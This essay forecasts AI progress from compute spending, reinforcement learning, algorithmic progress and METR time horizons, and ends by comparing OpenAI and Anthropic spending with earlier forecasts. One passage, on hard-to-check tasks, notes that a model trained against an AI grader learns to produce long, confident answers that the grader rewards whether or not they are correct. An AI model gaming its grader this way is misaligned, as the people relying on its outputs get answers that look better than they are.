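Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens while fixing a program, and a single token determines which file it edits. If training raises the probability of the right choice from 50% to 99%, the agent will almost always edit the right file, but the average loss will fall by less than 0.0001.

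Attempts to predict test scores from loss have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple linear law only 39% of the time. Small changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more encouraging, citing evidence that loss tracks capability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change. But leading developers work hard to improve their data, so that condition rarely holds between one generation of models and the next.

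Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, better than the 0.902 of o3, which had far more training in reasoning. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

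These figures come from a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Pachocki thinks the later methods mostly harness intelligence that pre-training has already produced, and points out that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76.

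A rough measurement suggests that both are partly right. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with downloadable weights that started from equally good base models. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pre-training.

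### Practice on tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that other half. In a typical set-up, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training reinforces successes and discourages failures in proportion to how far their scores are from the average. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so successes are 0.75 above it and failures 0.25 below. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and they have to get harder as the model improves.

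An agent's attempt at a task is a whole sequence of commands and results. Attempts in which the agent reads the error message before editing, or reruns the tests after a change, succeed more often, so training strengthens those habits without anyone having to write examples of good debugging.

The largest public study of how this scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the pass rate on similar problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve:

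share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*k*)

The possible gain is the difference between the starting pass rate and a ceiling. *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, *C*_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. With *k* = 2, close to the value in some of the experiments, doubling compute from *C*_mid raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50% to 80%. The next doubling raises it to 94% and the one after that to 98%, so returns can be very good for a while and then almost disappear.

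Many popular refinements to the training method only helped the model reach the ceiling sooner, but a few raised it. Doing the calculations in the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones, which makes it hard for a developer to choose a method using only short runs.

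Still, a developer can partly predict the results of a long training run before it finishes. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and the rest of the run closely followed the prediction.

A better starting model helped most. A much larger model trained with the same method overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. Spending on pre-training therefore also raises the return on spending on reinforcement learning. This is probably the best argument for Pachocki's view, though it comes from only two models.

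Developers have expanded reinforcement learning very quickly, partly because they started from so little. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 100,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, equal to 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. From DeepSeek's starting point, one tenfold increase would bring the share to 37.5%, and a second would bring reinforcement learning to almost four times the compute of pre-training. After that, reinforcement-learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget.

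Measured progress sped up when this expansion began. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This faster rate may not continue or increase further.

The rate at which models improve has roughly doubled once at each of two companies, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, whereas many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, each speed-up was a one-off gain, and more money will not necessarily produce another.

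Training agents on long tasks also takes a lot of compute. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much an agent can learn from each attempt. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including everything the model read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that an attempt of this length involves about a million tokens of output. The agent would then generate that many tokens to get a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information. In pre-training, by contrast, every token of text provides feedback.

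If attempts lengthen in proportion to tasks, each doubling of the time horizon also doubles the compute needed for each training signal, which is a serious obstacle to training on week-long projects. But the number of bits in a signal is a poor measure of how much skill an agent gains from it. One bit about whether a repair worked may help an agent more than thousands of bits about which word comes next. DeepSeek got large gains from reinforcement learning that used a few per cent as much compute as pre-training. Developers can also get several signals from a long attempt by rewarding intermediate steps, such as each test that passes.

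### Where success is hard to check

Almost all of the evidence above comes from mathematics and programming. Khatri and colleagues suggest future work on agents that act over many turns and on AI graders that use more compute.

People could grade the work that software cannot, but training needs a huge number of grades. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, each training step uses 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts, so a thousand steps use 768,000. At ten minutes each, grading them would take 128,000 hours of work, and the developer would have to wait for the grades before each update.

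Developers therefore often use another model as the grader, perhaps with a written list of criteria. The trained model then learns to produce whatever the grader rewards. If the grader gives higher scores to long, confident answers, the model will learn to produce them whether or not they are correct, and extra computing makes this worse. The grader's judgement therefore also limits how much the model can improve. For some work, nobody can give a reliable grade at the time. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

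A developer can hope that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and some clearly do. In Khatri and colleagues' study, gains on the training problems also appeared on a separate mathematics competition, though the competition problems were similar to the training ones. Bengio and colleagues described capabilities in early 2026 as "jagged", with systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

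Extra spending on reinforcement learning should bring forward this forecast's Automated Coder milestone more reliably than its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Much of an Automated Coder's work can be checked by running tests, but a Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, which is much harder to grade.

### Spending more while the agent works

A company can also get better results from a finished model by spending more each time it runs. The simplest way is to let the model reason longer before it answers. Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that moving from ordinary to reasoning models improved results about as much as using ten times more pre-training compute, though at a much higher cost per answer.

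Writing out intermediate steps does not improve the underlying model's predictions, so the gains from it don't show up in the loss. The loss for OpenAI's models has fallen much faster in 2026, but broader capability indices show no matching change in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because some models make better use of extra output tokens than others, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

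Another way is to try again when an attempt fails. The relevant price is then the cost per finished task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Suppose an agent with a 90-minute time horizon uses 16 million tokens on a 90-minute task, at an average cost of $2 per million tokens. Suppose also that token use grows in proportion to task length, and that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, following METR's S-shaped curve with *b* = 1.

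| Human time for the task | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per finished task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | $32 | 50% | $64 | $43 |
| 3 hours | $64 | 33% | $192 | $64 |
| 6 hours | $128 | 20% | $640 | $107 |

Under these assumptions, spending more can let an agent complete tasks well beyond its time horizon, but each hour of work becomes more expensive, and at some point hiring a person is cheaper. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to economic value unless the cost of reaching it is also known. For example, a new model with twice the horizon is a smaller advance if each hour of its work costs three times as much.

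The table also overstates the benefit of retries, because it treats attempts at the same task as independent. As noted earlier, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, one attempt completes 50% of the tasks. Six attempts complete about 66%, at up to six times the cost, and further attempts can't raise the total above 67%. Retrying also helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. This takes almost no effort for a program with good tests, but an expert may need longer to check a legal argument than to write one.

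Teams of agents divide the work instead of repeating it, which saves time if the parts are independent. If a fifth of a project consists of steps that must happen in order, ten agents can finish it about 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents could finish it more than five times as fast. The total cost usually rises, because each agent has to read the background and a person or another agent has to combine the results. The extra expense may still be worthwhile for a developer in a hurry.

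A developer pays for extra training once, however many tasks the model handles, but pays for longer reasoning on every task. If $100 million of extra training gave the same improvement as an extra dollar of reasoning per task, training would be cheaper for any developer whose model handles more than 100 million tasks. Longer reasoning is better suited to a small number of very valuable problems, including the developer's own research.

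### Experiments and the research equation

Khatri and colleagues' study also shows how much compute experiments use. To find a good training method, the team compared many variants in runs of up to 16,000 chip-hours each. The final run, at 100,000 chip-hours, used only a fraction of the study's total compute, much as OpenAI's final training runs accounted for only a fraction of its research spending.

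Economists have a standard way to describe how such effort turns into better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) (*E*^(1−α) *L*^α)^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, measured as a multiplier on training compute. If *A* doubles, the same training run produces a model that would previously have needed twice the compute. Effective compute is *A* multiplied by training compute. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is the rate at which *A* is rising. *E* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

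The exponent α sets the relative weight of labour and experiment compute (*E*). With α = 0.67, which Whitfill and colleagues cite as an estimate for OpenAI, a 1% increase in labour raises the combined input by 0.67%, and a 1% increase in experiment compute raises it by 0.33%. In this form of the equation, a company can always make up for fewer chips with more staff. For example, it could offset a halving of *E* with about 41% more labour. In practice, this substitution may be much harder, because researchers cannot run experiments without chips.

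λ measures how well research effort adds up. If λ = 1, doubling the combined input doubles the pace. If it is below 1, the pace rises by less, usually because people duplicate effort. Two teams may test the same idea without knowing it, or ten experiments may run at once when the result of the first would have made the other nine unnecessary.

β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth in algorithmic quality, which is proportional to *A*^−β for a given research effort. If β were zero, a team of constant size could improve its methods by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, each doubling of *A* makes the next doubling slower, as the team uses up the easier ideas.

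Suppose that λ = 0.7 and α = 0.67. If a company doubles both its experiment compute and its research labour, it finds better methods about 1.62 times as fast (2^0.7), rather than twice as fast. If it doubles only its experiment compute, it finds them about 1.17 times as fast (2^(0.33 × 0.7)).

Even that gain in speed is temporary. Algorithmic quality climbs faster at first, but the remaining ideas also get harder to find sooner, so the growth rate gradually returns to what it would have been. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes β about 0.74 in this example. With these values, a one-off doubling of both inputs eventually leaves *A* about 1.93 times as high as it would otherwise have been, while doubling only experiment compute leaves it about 1.24 times as high.

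Methods improve at a steady rate only if the inputs keep growing. The long-run growth rate of *A* is λ/β times the weighted average of the growth rates of experiment compute and labour. Whitfill and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year. With that staff growth, the equation gives about a 2.1-fold annual improvement in methods if experiment compute quadruples each year, and about 1.7-fold if it doubles. Slower growth in spending therefore slows algorithmic progress as well as growth in training compute, which is one reason the time horizon may respond strongly to compute. Labour can include work by AI systems, in which case *L* could grow much faster than any company can hire.

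The equation is a summary of past experience rather than a law, and the estimates of its exponents are uncertain. It treats good ideas as a steady product of effort, but a single discovery as important as the transformer could make *A* jump without any change in *E* or *L*.

### How fast the methods have improved

In 2024, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress by comparing hundreds of language models. They estimated that the computing needed to reach the same performance halved about every eight months, and that methods became roughly 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

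Whitfill and colleagues estimated a similar rate in a different way. They took the growth in time horizons and subtracted the part that more training compute could explain. The remainder was equivalent to a 3.5-fold improvement in methods each year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold. The 3.5-fold estimate has the advantage of including progress after pre-training. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks.

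In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing each change saved. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but when the team combined the changes in one model, they measured only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the total for small models was less than a hundredfold.

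That left a gap of more than a hundredfold. To look for the missing gains, the researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If extended to the typical large training runs of 2023, the trend implies an advantage of several hundredfold.

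Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and data. The correction hardly matters for small models but matters more as models get larger.

This estimate relies on a lot of extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and the analysis leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. The exact multiple could easily be wrong. The evidence that some gains grow with scale is much stronger, because Gundlach and colleagues directly measured the gap widening.

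### Buying compute and having ideas

If the value of an idea depends on scale, there is no single way to divide progress between computing and ideas. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, gives the example of an invention that halves the computing needed for a small AI model but cuts it to a tenth for a very large one.

Suppose a company adopts such an invention and also increases its training compute a hundredfold, enough to get the full tenfold saving. Its new model is as good as one trained with the old method on 1,000 times the original compute. If we count the invention first, it accounts for a factor of 2 and the extra chips for a factor of 500. If we count the chips first, they account for a factor of 100 and the invention for a factor of 10. Both calculations are correct, because much of the gain came from having the invention and the chips together.

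The measured rate of algorithmic progress is therefore partly a by-product of rising investment. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. The design's efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, even though the design hasn't changed, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

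Large budgets are more valuable than the scaling formula alone would suggest, because some ideas give larger gains at larger scale. A company that trains at the largest scale gains more from the same published idea than a university does. It can also discover ideas that others would miss, since an invention that looks useless in a small experiment may work well in a large one. But this dependence on scale also makes progress more fragile. If a chip shortage stopped training runs from growing, ideas that depend on scale would stop giving additional gains, and researchers would have a harder time finding new ones. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats this as a real possibility but notes that METR sees no bottleneck ahead.

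The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may be an example of ideas and computing arriving together. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the ideas it had stored up and then used the computing it had accumulated. gw offers this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, not as an established fact. If it is right, OpenAI cannot repeat the jump by spending the same amount again, and its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

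## How faster or slower spending moves the arrival date

A developer that gets more money can use it for a one-off increase in computing or for sustained faster growth in computing. A one-off increase brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, while faster growth brings each milestone forward by more than the one before.

Suppose that compute normally grows fourfold a year, and that one developer suddenly gets ten times as much as it would otherwise have had and keeps that advantage from then on. Without the extra money, it would have needed

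ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years

to reach the same amount of compute, where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute were the only thing holding the developer back, every later milestone would come 1.7 years earlier. It can't gain more than that, and in practice it will gain less, because its staff does not grow tenfold and new chips take time to produce better models.

By the same formula, a lasting doubling of spending moves the arrival date about six months earlier if compute is growing fourfold a year. Extra spending moves the date more when compute is growing more slowly.

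| Normal growth in compute per year | Most that a lasting doubling can gain | Most that a lasting tenfold increase can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 30 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months |
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 68 months |

Working out the effect of a change in the growth rate is harder, because it requires a model of how capability responds to compute.

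### How earlier models treated spending

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute, choosing the spending path by hand. The report assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double roughly every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. It also assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the compute needed at a similar pace.

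At those rates, a budget ten times larger brings the date forward by about two and a half years, or by about four years once spending has reached its ceiling. Cotra's median date was around 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022. GPT-4.5's training run cost roughly $400 million, less than half of what Cotra had allowed for, so a low spending forecast doesn't explain why her first date was so late.

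In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also built for Open Philanthropy, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, including some in chip design and AI research. Investors put in money faster once they see that AI works. Extra spending today therefore leads to more spending and quicker research later. In Davidson's central case, AI went from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, even though doing all of them required about ten thousand times as much effective compute.

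GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model, calculates the spending path rather than taking it as an input. It searches for the investment plan that gives people the highest long-run consumption, given how much automation would add to output. Investment under that plan is far higher than what companies were spending in 2025. The plan is a poor prediction of actual budgets because real investors doubt that the payoff will come and would not collect all of it if it did.

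### From growth in compute to growth in time horizons

These models forecast broad economic change. Whitfill and colleagues instead linked compute directly to METR's time horizon, in a paper from November 2025.

Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* training compute, *E* experiment compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms. The first assumption is that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

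*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

*F* can be any smooth function. For algorithmic progress, Whitfill and colleagues use the research equation from the previous section without its labour term:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

As before, the growth of *A* settles in the long run at λ/β times the growth of its inputs, here experiment compute alone:

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

Growth here means growth of the logarithm, so growing fourfold a year counts as twice as fast as growing twofold. Settling takes only months when compute grows as quickly as it has been.

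The last step is to combine the two equations. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, that is, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same.

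Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because METR's horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, which would be a strange coincidence if γ had been changing. If γ is constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

The model's most disputed assumption is that progress in AI methods does not depend on research labour. Under this assumption, without new chips, a company with a million AI researchers would improve its methods no faster than a company with no AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more computing. They chose the assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they expect the model to fail if such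 a feedback loop begins.

Some of the other assumptions are safer. The model leaves out the time companies take to turn chips into finished models, but a constant delay would shift all the dates without changing the growth rate. The assumption of a fixed split between training and experiments matters little unless one grows much faster than the other. It is riskier to assume that *F* will keep the same shape at horizons far longer than any in the data.

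### A test on two families of models

If γ is constant, models that share the same methods but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The lines for different model families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

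A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. It accounted for 90.6% of the variation left after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The largest models fell somewhat below the line.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest model had too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to replace each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave an elasticity of about 0.454. At that elasticity, ten times as much training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long if methods stayed the same.

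With λ/β at 0.95, the estimate cited earlier, the horizon grows 0.885 times as fast as research compute. METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days would then require compute to grow about 4.3-fold a year, close to OpenAI's rate in 2024 and 2025. These figures agree well, considering that they come from different data.

But two families are not much evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive. Both also date from before most developers began large-scale reinforcement learning. More importantly, the comparison covers only the effect of training compute. It does not test whether experiment compute alone drives better methods, which is the assumption critics are most likely to reject.

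### Why harder milestones slip more

Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon that doubles every seven months. Reaching a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings, or 24 months. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time rises to 14 months and reaching the same horizon takes 47 months.

In practice, a slowdown would probably begin after some further progress at the old rate. The last column of the table shows what happens if the slowdown begins a year from now. For 80% reliability, the table assumes a starting horizon of four hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it would be on METR's S-shaped curve with *b* = 1.

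| Target | Doublings away | Months with no slowdown | Growth halves now | Growth halves after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% reliability | 3.4 | 24 | 47 | 35 |
| Working month, 80% reliability | 5.4 | 38 | 75 | 63 |
| Working year, 50% reliability | 7.0 | 49 | 98 | 86 |

If spending growth slows after a year, the easiest target is delayed by about a year and the hardest by about three. The year of fast growth is the same for every target, but the more distant ones require more progress afterward, at the slower rate. A target reached before the slowdown isn't delayed.

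Whitfill and colleagues' projections follow this pattern. They estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and used the company's spending plan to project it to 2030. Under that plan, compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

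They also checked how much two of their assumptions matter. Adding human researchers back into the equation makes little difference if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example at the start of this section, the gain from a lasting tenfold increase in compute falls from 20 months to about 17, because the company has the same number of people to use the extra compute.

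That result depends on labour growing only as fast as a company can hire. With the same exponents, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. No company can hire that quickly, but AI systems that do research could conceivably provide that growth.

Allowing for diminishing returns makes a larger difference. Because the largest Llama and Qwen models had shown signs of levelling off, Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which the elasticity falls as compute rises. It fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. If returns do diminish, their main projections understate the delay.

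The easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is another reason to doubt a constant elasticity. Leading models crossed it in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the historical record may exaggerate how much each unit of compute extends the time horizon.

Progress has since sped up. By November 2026 the horizon's doubling time was about 3.6 months, while the leading developers' compute was still growing about fourfold a year. The ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has therefore nearly doubled, which is inconsistent with a constant elasticity. This could be because developers use reinforcement learning more heavily or because AI helps with research.

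### Newer spending plans

OpenAI's plans have also changed substantially since the paper. Whitfill and colleagues took the spending plan from a September 2025 article by The Information, whose headline gave a computing cost of $350 billion. That same month, Fortune (2025) reported more than $150 billion for 2025 through 2030, presumably using a narrower definition.

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. By July the projection had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the February figure covered compute while the $856 billion covered computing power and infrastructure, so part of the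 increase may reflect a change in definition.

For this forecast, the growth rate of spending matters more than the total. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Its spending would have to grow about 1.45-fold a year to total $600 billion over the five years to 2030, or about 1.64-fold a year to total $856 billion. Chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year under the smaller plan and 2.1-fold under the larger one. On a logarithmic scale, both rates are about half as fast as fourfold annual growth.

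Growth in OpenAI's planned training spending slows in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, OpenAI's early-2026 projections put training costs at $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. That leaves a little over $340 billion for 2028 through 2030, which allows growth of only about 30% a year after 2027.

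The newer plans provide far more compute but still include a slowdown at about the same time. If the whole increase from $350 billion to $856 billion were real and lasting, it would be worth at most about eight months of fourfold annual growth. But OpenAI has raised its plan repeatedly within a year. A plan for 2029 partly reflects what investors will accept today, and OpenAI may well raise it again.

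There is also a physical reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply, which long construction times limit. To keep quadrupling, capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It still expects progress to continue, since even constant spending keeps adding chips.

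The slowdown now looks likely to come too late to affect when models reach the one-month horizon. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is two doublings short of a working month. At the recent pace, the 50% horizon would reach a month around mid-2027. Even at seven months per doubling, it would do so around the start of 2028, so the projected date of 2033 looks much too late.

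Harder milestones could still be delayed. Suppose today's 80% horizon is ten hours and an Automated Coder needs 2,000 hours, as Kokotajlo's one-year threshold implies. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI reaches that level in early 2029. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, it gets there 14 months later, in spring 2030. This leaves out any further speed-up from AI research assistants.

### Twenty years or five?

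Forecasters who agree that compute growth will slow around the end of the decade can still disagree by more than a decade about when capable AI will arrive. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance within ten. In spring 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued for a roughly even chance of AGI by about 2030.

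Erdil uses revenue to estimate when AI could automate all remote work. People around the world earn perhaps $20 trillion a year from work that they could do remotely, so AI that did all of it should bring in about that much revenue. If revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing as it has, it would reach this level in seven to eight years. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then doubled at most twice more, after adjusting for inflation, in the next 25 years. If the growth rate of AI revenue falls by about 30% with each doubling, full automation of remote work is decades away.

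Erdil argues that AI would need a lot of inference compute to replace large numbers of people. He estimates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. In early 2025, the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of chips, which is close to world output per person, and that figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release.

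Todd looks at inputs and capabilities instead. Training compute was growing more than fourfold a year and better methods were making it about three times as effective each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. Reinforcement learning had just begun to produce good reasoning models, and developers could still scale it up enormously. Todd expected these trends to last until about 2028, when money, power, chips and trained researchers would start to run short. Growth would then slow and each year would bring a smaller chance of success, so he thought AGI would probably arrive either before the shortages or much later.

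A commenter on Todd's article objected that training a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's raw compute in 2028 would require about $360 billion of equipment, not the tens of billions Todd had allowed. Todd replied that the article's estimate had counted better methods as well as more chips. The commenter doubted that most efficiency gains survive such large increases in scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grew with scale, which partly answers that objection, but many smaller gains may still disappear.

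The two forecasts are about slightly different events. Todd focused mainly on AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research, and accepted that automating all remote work might take much longer. Erdil thinks this difference matters little, because a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work and a shortage of compute for experiments would limit what automated researchers could do. Erdil saw about a 10% chance that methods would suddenly improve ten times as fast over the following decade with little growth in compute.

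Since then, revenue has not slowed in the way Erdil expected. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue reached $105 billion in about August 2026, after more than tripling in eight months. Revenue per chip seems to have risen too. Anthropic earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. If an H100's worth of computing costs $2 an hour, that is about $30,000 a year in revenue per H100, three times Erdil's figure for the industry. The industry average may be lower, however, because Anthropic is unusually successful.

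Capabilities have also improved faster than the trend Todd used. The best models had a horizon of a little under an hour in early 2025, and at seven months per doubling they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Their actual horizon is about a working week. Erdil's argument remains stronger for full automation than for research. Revenue of $105 billion would still have to double more than seven times to reach $20 trillion, and the internet companies' growth collapsed after their revenue had doubled about ten times.

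### Checking a forecast of both spending and capability

Most forecasts predict either AI spending or when capable agents will arrive, but not both, so it is hard to test how well people estimate arrival dates from spending. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted both. Its spending path comes from one of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

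| Measure | Forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| World AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | About $479 billion for AI servers alone, or nearly $1 trillion for all AI capital expenditure |
| World stock of AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | About 20 million sold, of which perhaps 12–16 million in operation |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
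| Leading company's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion expected (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | About $36 billion expected at OpenAI, but $33 billion in nine months at Anthropic |

These comparisons are rough. Dean gives lower compute costs elsewhere in the same supplement, $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026, which would put actual spending further ahead of the forecast. OpenAI's $16 billion covers only rented cloud computing. Its total spending in 2025 was $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Still, on almost any definition, spending has matched or exceeded the forecast. By the broadest measure, the $1 trillion that Dean expected in 2027 has arrived about a year early.

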